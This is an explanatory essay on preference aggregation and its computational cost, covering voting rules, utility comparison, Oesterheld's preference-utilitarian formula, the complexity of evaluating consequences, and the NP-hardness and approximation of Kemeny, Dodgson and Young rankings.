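# Approximating the aggregation of preferences with limited computation and intelligence

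## What is preference aggregation, and what makes it costly?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what many individuals want into one collective choice or ranking of the options. Elections do this, as does a family choosing a holiday together or a company training a language model on ratings from people who disagree about which answer is better. Social choice theory is the field that studies this task. Economists, mathematicians, philosophers and political scientists built most of it, and computer scientists joined them in the late 1980s.

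The problems are much older than the field. *Introduction to Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues) retells a case that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger described in 105 AD. The senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute a group of prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters, though fewer than half of the senate. A senator who wanted a harsh sentence then withdrew the proposal of execution, and its supporters switched to banishment. Banishment won without any senator needing to change his opinion of the prisoners.

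In the eighteenth century two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, argued over rival voting rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern mathematical form in 1951 and proved that no rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of mild conditions when there are three or more options. Most later work ignored how much calculation a rule requires. This was a serious omission because, as Brandt and colleagues remark, nobody would accept a voting rule that takes years to produce an outcome.

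### Preferences, rankings and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". This differs from the claim that X is better than Y regardless of who is judging.

Suppose a person can compare every pair of options (completeness), and whenever she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she also likes X at least as much as Z (transitivity). Her comparisons then form a ranking of the options from best to worst, also called an ordinal preference. A ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers one option to another, so someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee has the same ranking as someone who prefers tea because coffee makes her ill.

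A utility function, or cardinal preference, represents the strength of preferences by giving each option a number, so that the gaps between the numbers show how much more the person wants one option than another. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to get such numbers from choices between gambles. If a person finds getting Y for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between X and Z, then Y's number is halfway between those of X and Z. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

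A preference profile lists every individual's preferences over the options. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective choice or ranking.

### Three neighbours and an empty plot

Four rules are enough to show how much the choice of rule matters. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time, and the winner, if there is one, is the option that beats all the others. The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each ranking (with three options, two points for first place, one for second and none for last) and adds them up. The utilitarian sum adds the utilities that individuals attach to an option, and "social welfare" usually means this total. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, who published a paper on bargaining in 1950, multiplies people's gains from an option. Each person's gain is their utility from the option minus their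 utility from a fallback outcome, which occurs if the group agrees on nothing.

Suppose Ruth, Tomas and Ines share an empty plot behind their houses and can build one thing on it. Ruth and Tomas have small children, and Ines repairs furniture for a living. The fallback is to leave the plot empty, which counts as zero for all three. For now, we assume their numbers are on a common scale.

| | Playground | Garden | Workshop |
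|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Tomas | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ines | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Borda points | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of utilities | 13 | 14 | **17** |
| Nash product | 36 | **100** | 15 |

Ruth and Tomas outvote Ines in every comparison between the playground and another option, so the playground wins the majority vote. It also wins the Borda count. The workshop has the highest sum because it is worth 15 to Ines. The garden has the highest product because one small factor keeps a product small, and the garden is the only option whose value isn't close to zero for anyone.

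Majority voting and the Borda count could not have picked clearly different winners here. With three people and strict rankings, a majority winner takes at least two of the three votes against each of its two rivals, which gives it at least four Borda points. A rival can get at most four, from one vote against the winner and three against the remaining option. In a larger group, the two rules can pick different winners. Brandt and colleagues give an example with eleven voters, simplified from one that Condorcet described in 1788. Four voters rank Peter first, then Paul, then James. Three rank Paul first, then James, then Peter. Two rank Paul first, then Peter, then James, and the last two rank James first, then Peter, then Paul. Paul wins the Borda count with 14 points to Peter's 12, but Peter wins under majority voting, because six of the eleven prefer him to Paul and six prefer him to James.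 If two more voters join who rank James first, Peter second and Paul last, majority voting has no winner, because Peter beats Paul, Paul beats James, and James beats Peter.

Majority voting and the sum can choose different options when people's stakes differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that, for a choice between two options, majority rule gives the largest total utility when everyone has the same amount to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the largest total comes from a weighted vote in which each person's weight is proportional to his or her stake. In the choice between the playground and the workshop, Ruth and Tomas each have 5 units at stake and Ines has 14, so Ines outweighs the other two and the weighted vote agrees with the sum. But setting those weights requires knowing the stakes, and a ballot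 that collects only rankings doesn't provide them.

### Four steps and what each one costs

An aggregator with unlimited time and knowledge could learn everyone's preferences, put them on a common scale, predict what each option would lead to, and then compute which option comes out best.

Learning what people want takes up their time and often requires more thought than they have given the matter. Someone who knows she wants A has no reason to work out how B, C and D compare, and usually has not done so. Reflection or a few more questions may fill such a gap, but other gaps remain however many questions are asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Watching people is easier than asking them, but behaviour can mislead. The textbook chapter *Aggregation*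 describes a smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are available. He may prefer healthier food but give in to whatever is within reach, so the obvious inference that he prefers Doritos may be wrong. People also misreport their preferences deliberately when it helps them, as the supporters of the death penalty in Pliny's senate could have done by pretending to favour banishment. Asking only for rankings, and not for the strength of preferences, saves effort but can lead to choices that produce less welfare, a loss that researchers measure as distortion.

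Putting utilities on a common scale takes effort, and it also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one individual's gain is larger or smaller than another's. It is far from obvious what evidence could settle that judgment. Suppose Ines had reported her utilities in units five times as large, so that the playground, the garden and the workshop came out at 0.2, 0.8 and 3. Her preferences would be the same, but the sums would be 12.2, 10.8 and 5, and the playground would now win. The Nash product avoids this problem, because the new units divide all three products by five and the garden still wins. But it depends heavily on the fallback. If leaving the plot empty were ten units worse for Ruth and for Tomas (because it attracts rats, say), the products in the original units would be 256, 900 and 1,815, and the workshop would win, though nobody's view of the three projects had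 changed.

People mostly care about results, but the options they face are actions and policies. Whether a person prefers wood to bricks, for example, depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a wall. Stated preferences therefore depend on predictions, which can be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting it, because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their preference is unanimous but a poor guide to what would be good for them. To do better, an aggregator would have to predict the consequences itself. Consequences have no natural stopping point, so an exact answer would require the effects of every option on every person for the rest of time.

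The last step takes computing time. For the three neighbours the time is negligible, since they need only three additions and a comparison of the totals. It becomes substantial when the options are combinations of many smaller choices, such as whole budgets, timetables or committees.

### Fast methods, hard problems and guarantees

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input (polynomial time). If the time grows with the square of the input, twice as many ballots take four times as long, which is usually manageable. The Borda count is fast because it needs only one pass through the ballots. A method whose work doubles with each added option is not fast in this sense and soon becomes impractical.

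Suppose a town wants the smallest committee on which every resident has at least one member they accept, and each resident has named exactly two acceptable candidates. The town can easily check a proposed committee by going through the list of residents and seeing whether each has an acceptable member on it, but finding the smallest such committee is much harder. With sixty candidates, there are about 4.2 quadrillion possible committees of twenty, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need more than 130 years.

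This is a classic problem known as vertex cover, and it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found such a method despite enormous efforts, nor has anyone proved that none exists. Brandt and colleagues call NP-hardness very strong evidence that a problem is intractable.

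NP-hardness concerns worst cases. No known method is fast on every possible input, but many actual inputs are much easier. For example, a fast exact method exists if the town's candidates belong to two parties and every resident has named one from each. Even without such structure, general-purpose optimisation software works well on many, though not all, families of NP-hard problems. It would normally handle a town with sixty candidates easily, without the 130 years needed to list every committee.

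When an exact answer would take too long to compute, a fast method may still guarantee a limit on how far its answer is from the best one. Suppose the town clerk goes down the list of residents and adds both of a resident's candidates whenever neither is on the committee yet. No two residents who triggered an addition share a candidate, because the later one would then already have had a member on the committee. Any committee that satisfies the town must therefore contain at least one separate candidate for each of these residents, and the clerk's contains exactly two. So the clerk's committee is at most twice as large as the smallest possible one, and the clerk can be sure of this without knowing the smallest size.

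That factor of two is an approximation ratio, a guaranteed bound on how far a fast method's result can fall short of the optimum. When the aim is to maximize something, such as social welfare, a ratio of two means that the method always reaches at least half of the best possible value. The bound holds for every input, and typical results are often much better. But a guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The best sum for the three neighbours was 17, so a method with a ratio of two has to find an option worth at least 8.5, and all three options meet that bound.

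### What is best and how to choose

Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, have long faced the complaint that their ideal is an exact calculation nobody can carry out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the theory seems to require people to calculate all the consequences of each act for everyone. The usual reply separates a standard of rightness, which defines the best choice, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections from the practical difficulty of applying the theory fail because they confuse the two. Golfers don't solve equations before they swing, even though the laws of physics determine where the ball lands. Similarly, an investor whose only standard is total return may still do best to buy an index fund and stop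 thinking about it.

Calculating takes time, and people who try it make mistakes, so following simple rules instead can be better by the utilitarian standard itself. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher, suggested that a small group who were better at calculating might apply the standard directly while everyone else kept to the rules. Critics object that a standard no longer matters if nobody consults it. Defenders reply that people can still use it to compare decision procedures and to improve them with experience.

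Measuring how much a shortcut in aggregation loses requires a standard of this kind. We also have to specify which standard we are using, because the size of the loss depends on it. Suppose the three neighbours take a show of hands instead of measuring utilities, and build the playground. They lose 4 units out of a possible 17 by the sum of utilities, 64 out of 100 by the Nash product, and nothing by majority rule.

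## How large is the task if nothing is simplified?

The example of the three neighbours came with a list of names and a table of utilities, but an aggregator in the real world is given neither. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) tried to derive both from a physical description of the world alone. The resulting formula is about as close as anyone has come to writing down the exact task.

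Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best course of events is the one that satisfies everyone's preferences most in total. Economists, most notably John Harsanyi, have formalized it, but their models start with a fixed set of agents who have known utility functions and stand outside the world they act on. Real people and animals are physical objects made of the same matter as their surroundings. Physics doesn't specify which objects are agents or what they prefer, so a complete formula has to define both.

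### A world made of cells

Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, which is a set of cells that are each in one of a finite number of states, such as black or white. At each time step, a fixed rule determines the next state of all the cells from their present state. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for squares on a grid produce patterns that travel, collide and build other patterns.

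A history h is the whole sequence of states from the first time step onwards. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at one time step. If such a universe contained a cat, the cat at a given moment would be a structure, and so would its left ear, or the cat plus half of the sofa. A utility function u assigns a number to each history.

### Inferring what a structure wants

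Suppose we came across an odd organism and wanted to know its preferences. We could put it in different environments and watch how it changes them. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, the organism may be pursuing it. But entropy rises around every organism, and we don't conclude that they all want entropy. We could also invent a contrived utility function to fit whatever the organism did.

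Oesterheld handles both problems with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If s is a structure at a particular time step, then

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

The left-hand side is the probability that u is the utility function of s. This probability needs an interpretation, because the physical structure has no true utility function hidden inside it. Oesterheld interprets it by imagining that somebody chose the structure to maximize u. This reverses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with goals.

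The likelihood P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with the goal u would have picked s from all the structures that could occupy the same cells. It is high when s brings about u well and few alternatives do so equally well. Almost any structure would raise entropy, so each one has a tiny likelihood under that goal.

P(u), the prior, is the plausibility of u before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior that Ray Solomonoff devised as a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a utility function less weight the longer the computer program needed to describe it, so contrived functions get little weight.

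The denominator, P(s), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all utility functions. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the utility functions add up to one.

Suppose a creature wants one of two things, to stay near light or to make copies of itself. Light is the simpler goal, so it has a prior of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for copying. Someone who wanted light would have chosen this creature's structure with probability 0.2, and someone who wanted copies with probability 0.6. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.14 for light and 0.18 for copying. Dividing by their sum, 0.32, gives final probabilities of about 0.44 for light and 0.56 for copying. The creature's structure favours copying by three to one, which slightly outweighs the prior odds of seven to three for light.

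### Adding up the whole world

The formula never decides which candidate is correct. It defines the welfare W of a structure as the average of all the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities:

W(s) = Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

Suppose history A scores 10 for light and 4 for copying, while history B scores 6 and 8. The creature's welfare is about 6.6 in A and 7.1 in B, so B is better for it.

The welfare of the world is then the sum over all time steps i, all structures s that exist at each step, and all utility functions u:

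Total welfare of h = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ P(u | s) × u(h)

The best history is the one with the highest total. The formula needs no list of persons because it includes every finite set of cells. Oesterheld assumes that meaningless structures, such as a cat together with half of a sofa, have most of their probability on constant utility functions. A constant function gives every history the same number, so it doesn't affect which history is best.

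Even a tiny world, such as a ten-by-ten grid of cells, contains 2¹⁰⁰ structures if every set of cells counts as one. That is more than a million trillion trillion, and the formula goes through all of them at every time step. It also counts the same cat many times, since the cat without one whisker is a structure too and presumably wants much the same things. Large and long-lived animals may therefore count for far more than small ones, a result few preference utilitarians intend.

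### Why nobody can run the formula

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its exact values. Doing so would require determining which of all possible programs eventually finish and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A computer can approximate the values more closely by running more and more programs, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. The likelihood can't be used yet either, because it depends on what a rational chooser would do, and decision theorists still disagree about that.

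The sums have infinitely many terms and may have no finite value. The innermost sum is over utility functions, and a short program can multiply a utility function by an astronomically large number, so the utilities can grow faster than the prior shrinks. Oesterheld notes that confining all utilities to a range such as 0 to 1 avoids infinite utilities. But the total can still be infinite, because a world without end can contain infinitely many structures with positive welfare.

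Two infinite totals can sometimes still be compared term by term. Suppose two endless histories both produce one unit of welfare per step, except that the first has five extra units at step three. Both totals are infinite, but the differences between them sum to five, so the first history is better. Oesterheld proposes this test in general: h is better than h′ if

Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ [u(h) × P(u | s) − u(h′) × P(u | s′)] > 0

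where s′ is the structure that occupies the same cells at the same step in h′. Where the test gives no verdict, the two histories are incomparable or roughly equal.

This doesn't always work, because the value of an infinite sum of gains and losses can depend on the order of the terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on adds up to about 0.69, but the same terms add up to about 0.35 if two negative terms follow each positive one. Regions of space have no natural order, so an aggregator could change the verdict by starting the count somewhere else.

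Oesterheld's only open assumption is that the utility functions share a common scale. Rescaling a single utility function could change which history is best, just as changing Ines's units changed which project had the highest sum. Oesterheld sets this problem aside, hoping that the result is fair enough because the derivation treats all structures equally.

Applying the formula to our own universe would also require translating it into real physics and having full information about every particle. Oesterheld says the formula is incomputable "in theory and practice" and doesn't intend it as a decision procedure for humans, though it might in theory serve as a specification for an artificial intelligence. Because the formula can't be computed, nobody can check whether it agrees with our moral judgments. Oesterheld also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

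The paper proposes no method of approximation. It comes closest in a footnote, where it suggests asking the odd organism what it would do, or inferring its behaviour from its internals, instead of testing it in many environments. Practical methods of aggregation mostly start by questioning beings that we already recognize as having preferences.

### The cost of working out consequences

Even if we had everyone's preferences on a common scale, we would still have to find the action with the best consequences. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgment into computers, have studied how much computation this takes.

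*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) compares hedonism, consequentialism and deontologism, which judges actions by rules and duties. For each, Reynolds defined a condition that an acceptable action must satisfy and analysed the time needed to check it. Hedonism's condition took the least time to check, and the other two were equally complex. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, reports that Reynolds found both take exponential time in the worst case.

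A later analysis conflicts with Reynolds's surprising result that following rules takes as much computation as calculating consequences. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) point out that a utilitarian can't judge the steps of a plan one at a time, because a step that lowers utility now may be necessary for a large gain later. In 2020 the same three researchers showed that checking a plan against some deontological principles takes time proportional to the plan's length, whereas the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class and at least as hard as anything in NP. The disagreement with Reynolds suggests that the amount of computation an ethical theory requires depends a great deal on how one turns it into a computational problem.

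The task is large partly because actions can be combined. A town might have thirty possible projects and a perfect forecaster who needs one second to state the total welfare from any set of them. If the town can carry out only one project, the forecaster can evaluate every option in half a minute. If it can carry out one or two, there are 465 options, which take less than eight minutes. If it can carry out any number, there are 1,073,741,823 sets, which take 34 years. If the order of the projects also matters, there are about 7 × 10³² possible plans.

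Real forecasters also face uncertainty. Bayesian networks, a common tool for reasoning about causes, are diagrams in which arrows connect events to the events they influence, with probabilities attached. Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is also NP-hard. Acting repeatedly on partial information is harder still. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Madani and colleagues showed in 2003 that no algorithm can solve the problem in every case when the number of steps is unlimited.

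Finally, the consequences of an action depend on how other people respond. Game theorists often predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has at least one, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that finding the equilibrium with the highest total utility is NP-hard, and Conitzer and Sandholm later proved that even getting close to that total is NP-hard. The problem becomes much easier if people can coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. A computer can then quickly find the arrangement with the highest total utility for a game written out as a full table of payoffs.

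### Breadth against depth

An agent who can't follow every consequence for everyone has to cut something. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, treat this as a choice between breadth and depth. They describe the world as a network in which each node is a being that matters morally and each link means that one being affects another. A limited agent works with a simplified network that lumps some beings together. Breadth, b, is the number of nodes and links in the simplified network, and depth, H, is the number of time steps over which the agent follows the consequences. The cost is

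Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

The first term is the effort of representing the network, and the second is the effort of following events through it. The constants α and β weight the two terms, and p (at least 1) determines how fast the effort grows with depth. If the total effort is large and fixed, the greatest depth an agent can reach is roughly proportional to b^(−1/p). Doubling the breadth then halves the depth if p is 1, and reduces it by about 30 per cent if p is 2.

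This trade-off follows from the cost formula, which Kanwal and colleagues chose partly because it is easy to work with. The formula leaves out the search among alternative plans, which in the worst case grows exponentially with depth, so the real trade-off may be quite different.

Their worked example is more informative. A moderator oversees five users of an online platform. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and one is a connector who links the two camps. Sanctioning a user immediately reduces that user's polarization but causes resentment, which spreads to others and fades slowly. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or both the extremists and the connector. The table gives the total welfare under each policy depending on how far ahead the moderator looks, with the better value in bold.

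| Steps ahead | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector and ends up about 0.32 worse off than necessary, a loss Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. Too little breadth causes the same loss. If the moderator's model groups the connector with the extremists, the moderator can't sanction the extremists alone, and looking further ahead doesn't help. But a model with three groups (extremists, connector, moderates) causes no regret, although it is simpler than the full network. So the regret a simplification causes can depend more on which distinctions it keeps than on how many.

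These numbers come from an invented case with invented settings, so they show that such reversals can happen, but not how often. The example also makes looking ahead easier than it might be, because each step counts for only 90 per cent as much as the one before. Everything after the fiftieth step therefore carries less than half a per cent of the total weight, and the moderator can safely ignore it. Many utilitarians reject such a discount, since suffering isn't less bad when it happens later. Oesterheld's formula has no discount, so an aggregator could not safely stop looking ahead at any point.

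Kanwal and colleagues also observe that people with the same values can disagree because they spend their limited effort differently. For example, two users who both want a calmer platform might vote for different sanctions because one looked two steps ahead and the other looked ten. Aggregating their preferences by counting votes would treat this difference in forecasts as a difference in what they want.

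### What worst-case hardness shows about ordinary choices

The theorems concern worst cases, so they don't show that nobody, human or machine, could reliably do what is best. Faster hardware doesn't help much with worst cases, because each additional project doubles the number of sets the town has to consider. A forecaster a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more projects in the same time.

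But many everyday choices are probably far from the worst case. The town must search through a billion sets of projects only if the projects can affect each other's value in arbitrary ways. If their values add up, the town can judge each project separately and finish in half a minute. A new park bench, for example, has little effect on whether the town should repair its sewers. Similarly, calculating probabilities is fast when the causes form a simple chain, and Dagum and Luby found in 1997 that fast approximation is possible when no probabilities are extreme.

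Ordinary choices also repeat. Stenseke and Balkenius simulated agents that faced ten kinds of recurring situation, in which each possible action had a fixed value between −40 and +40. One agent tried every action, recorded the values, and compared them all each time the situation recurred. Another also tried every action but then stored the best one as a rule. Both achieved the best possible results, but the second used a twentieth of the computation. (The philosopher R. M. Hare gave everyday moral rules a similar role.) This saving in computation depends on situations recurring exactly and on trial and error being harmless, and Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that real environments are far more complex.

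Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, suggests that distinguishing a standard from a decision procedure may even lead a consequentialist to give up calculation altogether. On that view, the theorems show that exhaustive calculation is often a bad way to decide, but they don't show that the standard is wrong. Choosing a good way to decide is itself a problem, and the theorems don't guarantee that it is easy.

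In another respect, ordinary choices are harder than the theorems suggest, because real forecasters have to find out the causes and their probabilities. The results on Bayesian networks take these as given, and the town had a perfect forecaster. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors keep growing. If they double every two days, forecasting twenty days further ahead with the same accuracy requires measurements about a thousand times as precise. No computer can predict whether Ruth and Tomas's children will still want a playground in five years, or whether Ines will still be repairing furniture.

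## Which aggregation rules are hard to compute, and how well can they be approximated?

Once the forecasting is done and an aggregator has every individual's complete ranking of the options, the remaining work depends on the aggregation rule. Plurality, which picks the option with the most first-place rankings, takes one pass through the ballots, as does the Borda count. Pairwise majority voting takes somewhat longer because it compares every pair of options, and 20 options form 190 pairs. It is still fast, but it sometimes has no winner.

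A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise vote. Kemeny, Dodgson and Young each devised a rule that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and gives an answer even if there isn't. All three rules are NP-hard to compute.

### A majority cycle among seven voters

Suppose seven people rank three options. Three rank them in the order A, B, C; two in the order B, C, A; and two in the order C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, and B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A by four to three. Any ranking must therefore contradict at least one of these majorities.

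In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters. A disagreement is counted each time a voter orders a pair of options differently from the ranking. The ranking A, B, C disagrees with two voters about A and B, two about B and C, and four about A and C, so its total is 8.

| Order | Disagreements on A and B | on B and C | on A and C | Total |
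|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| B, C, A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

A, B, C wins, and the only majority it overrules is the narrowest one.

Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, give two reasons why the Kemeny rule is attractive. First, if a correct ranking exists, and each further disagreement with it makes a ballot less likely by a constant factor, the Kemeny ranking is the one most likely to be correct. Second, Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, which include ranking a Condorcet winner first, treating all options alike, and consistency. Consistency means that if two groups separately arrive at the same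 ranking, they also arrive at it when they vote together.

Three options can be ordered in six ways, five in 120, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. A computer that scored a billion orders per second would need about 77 years to score every order of twenty options. But a large number of possible orders doesn't by itself make a rule hard to compute. The Borda ranking is also one of those 2.4 quintillion orders, and sorting the options by their points finds it immediately. The Kemeny rule is hard because nobody knows a comparably fast method, and there probably isn't one.

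### Why these rules are hard

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard. The proof treats an election as a network, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pairwise vote, labeled with the margin. In the example, the arrows from A to B and from B to C have margins of 3, and the arrow from C to A has a margin of 1. The Kemeny ranking comes from finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal leaves no cycle, which here is the single arrow from C to A. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains that the rule is hard because we can invent voters whose majorities reproduce any given network. A fast method for the Kemeny rule would therefore also find such a set quickly in any network, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

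Finding a Kemeny ranking is hard even with only three voters. If there are two, either ballot is already a Kemeny ranking. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001) that the problem is hard with four voters, and asked whether it is also hard with three. Peters proved in July 2026 that it is, using a construction that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found and Peters simplified. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change any pairwise margin, so the problem is also hard with five voters, which had been an open question too.

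*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proves the three-voter result and shows how much agreement makes the problem easy. If every pairwise majority is larger than two thirds, sorting by majority gives the Kemeny ranking, because the majorities can't form a cycle. Each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three can't all exceed two thirds. If majorities of two thirds or less are allowed, the problem is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters of three or more.

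The Kemeny rule is hard to compute only when there are many options. A national election with five candidates is easy even with millions of voters, because ten pairwise tallies are enough to score all 120 possible rankings.

Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) published a different rule in 1876. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours on the ballots that would make it the Condorcet winner, and the lowest score wins. In the example, A needs one more voter to prefer it to C, which takes one swap on a B, C, A ballot. B and C each need two swaps, so A wins again. Peyton Young's 1977 rule removes voters instead of changing their ballots. An option's Young score is the smallest number of voters that must be removed so that it beats or ties every other option. A needs one removal, and B and C need three each.

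Bartholdi and colleagues proved that Dodgson's rule is NP-hard too. Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* draws the "delicious paradox" that a candidate's term might expire before anyone can work out that the candidate won. (Hardness can also be useful, if it keeps voters from working out how to gain by misreporting.)

Finding the winner under these rules is probably harder than the problems in NP. A list of swaps quickly proves that an option's Dodgson score is at most 12, but there is no obvious short proof that every other option needs at least 12. If we had an oracle that instantly answered any list of NP questions, we could ask whether each option's score is at most each possible number, then find the winner from the answers. Complexity theorists call this power "parallel access to NP". Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (1997), in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, proved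 that finding the Dodgson winner is among the hardest problems solvable this way. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* proves the same for Young's rule, and a result from 2005 covers Kemeny's. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, note that Dodgson's was the first real-world problem proved complete for this class.

### Approximating the Kemeny ranking

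The aim here is to minimize disagreements, so a ratio of 2 means that a ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking.

A simple way to get this ratio is to return the submitted ballot with the fewest total disagreements with the others. Consider the ballot closest to the Kemeny ranking. Its disagreements with any other ballot can't exceed its own disagreements with the Kemeny ranking plus the other ballot's. Summed over all voters, the first part is at most the Kemeny total, because the closest ballot is at least as close as the average one, and the second part equals the Kemeny total. The closest ballot's total is therefore at most twice the Kemeny total, and the returned ballot's total is no larger. *How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) notes that a ballot drawn at random achieves the same ratio, but only on average.

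The bound of 2 is nearly tight. Suppose ten voters rank twenty options in a common order, except that each voter swaps a different pair of neighbours. The common order has 10 disagreements with the ballots in total, one per voter. Each submitted ballot has 18, because it disagrees with each of the other nine on two pairs.

A method by Ailon, Charikar and Newman picks an option at random as the pivot, puts every option that beats the pivot ahead of it and all others behind it, and then does the same within each part until everything is in order. If the majorities contain no cycle, as with the ten voters, the result is the Kemeny ranking. If there is a cycle, the result depends on which pivot is picked. In the seven-voter example, pivot B gives A, B, C with 8 disagreements, while pivot A gives C, A, B and pivot C gives B, C, A, with 10 disagreements each, for an average of about 9.3.

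The random pivot also has a ratio of 2 on average, but its bad cases are different from the random ballot's. Running both and keeping the better result lowers the ratio to 11/7, about 1.57. *Deterministic Pivoting Algorithms for Constrained Ranking and Clustering Problems* (Van Zuylen and Williamson, 2009) showed how to choose pivots without randomness, so the same ballots always give the same outcome.

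Linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing a total under simple constraints, does better still. For each pair of options a and b, let x(a,b) be 1 if a comes before b and 0 if it comes after. The constraints are

x(a,b) + x(b,a) = 1 for every pair

x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a) ≥ 1 for every three options, in either direction

The second line rules out cycles. The goal is to minimize the total number of disagreements, which is the sum of x(a,b) times the number of voters who prefer b to a. If every x must be 0 or 1, this is exactly the Kemeny problem, so it is hard. If fractions such as 0.5 are allowed, a computer can solve it quickly. The fractional solution isn't a ranking, but pivoting again can turn it into a ranking, this time placing each option before or after the pivot with a probability equal to the corresponding fraction. Keeping the better of this ranking and a random ballot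 gives a ratio of 4/3.

We can also use the fractional solution to bound how far a ranking is from the optimum. Its total can never exceed the Kemeny total, because allowing fractions only adds possibilities. If the fractional total is 1,000 and our ranking has 1,020 disagreements, the ranking is within 2 per cent of the optimum, even though the general guarantee is only 33 per cent.

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy devised a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is the best kind of guarantee theory allows for an NP-hard problem of this kind. For any error ε above 0, such as 0.1, the scheme provides a fast method that returns a ranking with an expected total of less than 1 + ε times the optimum. The method starts from a rough ranking and moves single options up or down until no such move helps. It then divides the ranking into smaller and smaller stretches. For each stretch, it also computes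 an alternative order by sampling, with an error of at most a tiny fraction of the number of pairs, and keeps whichever order has the lower total.

This works because there are two cases, and one of the tools handles each. If voters disagree a lot, the optimum itself is large, so an error that is small compared with the number of pairs is also small compared with the optimum. If voters mostly agree, the starting order is already nearly right, and dividing it does little damage. The scheme is far too slow to use in practice. The bound on its running time includes the sixth power of the number of options and a factor that grows roughly like 2^(1/ε). For an error of 1 per cent, that factor is roughly 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰.

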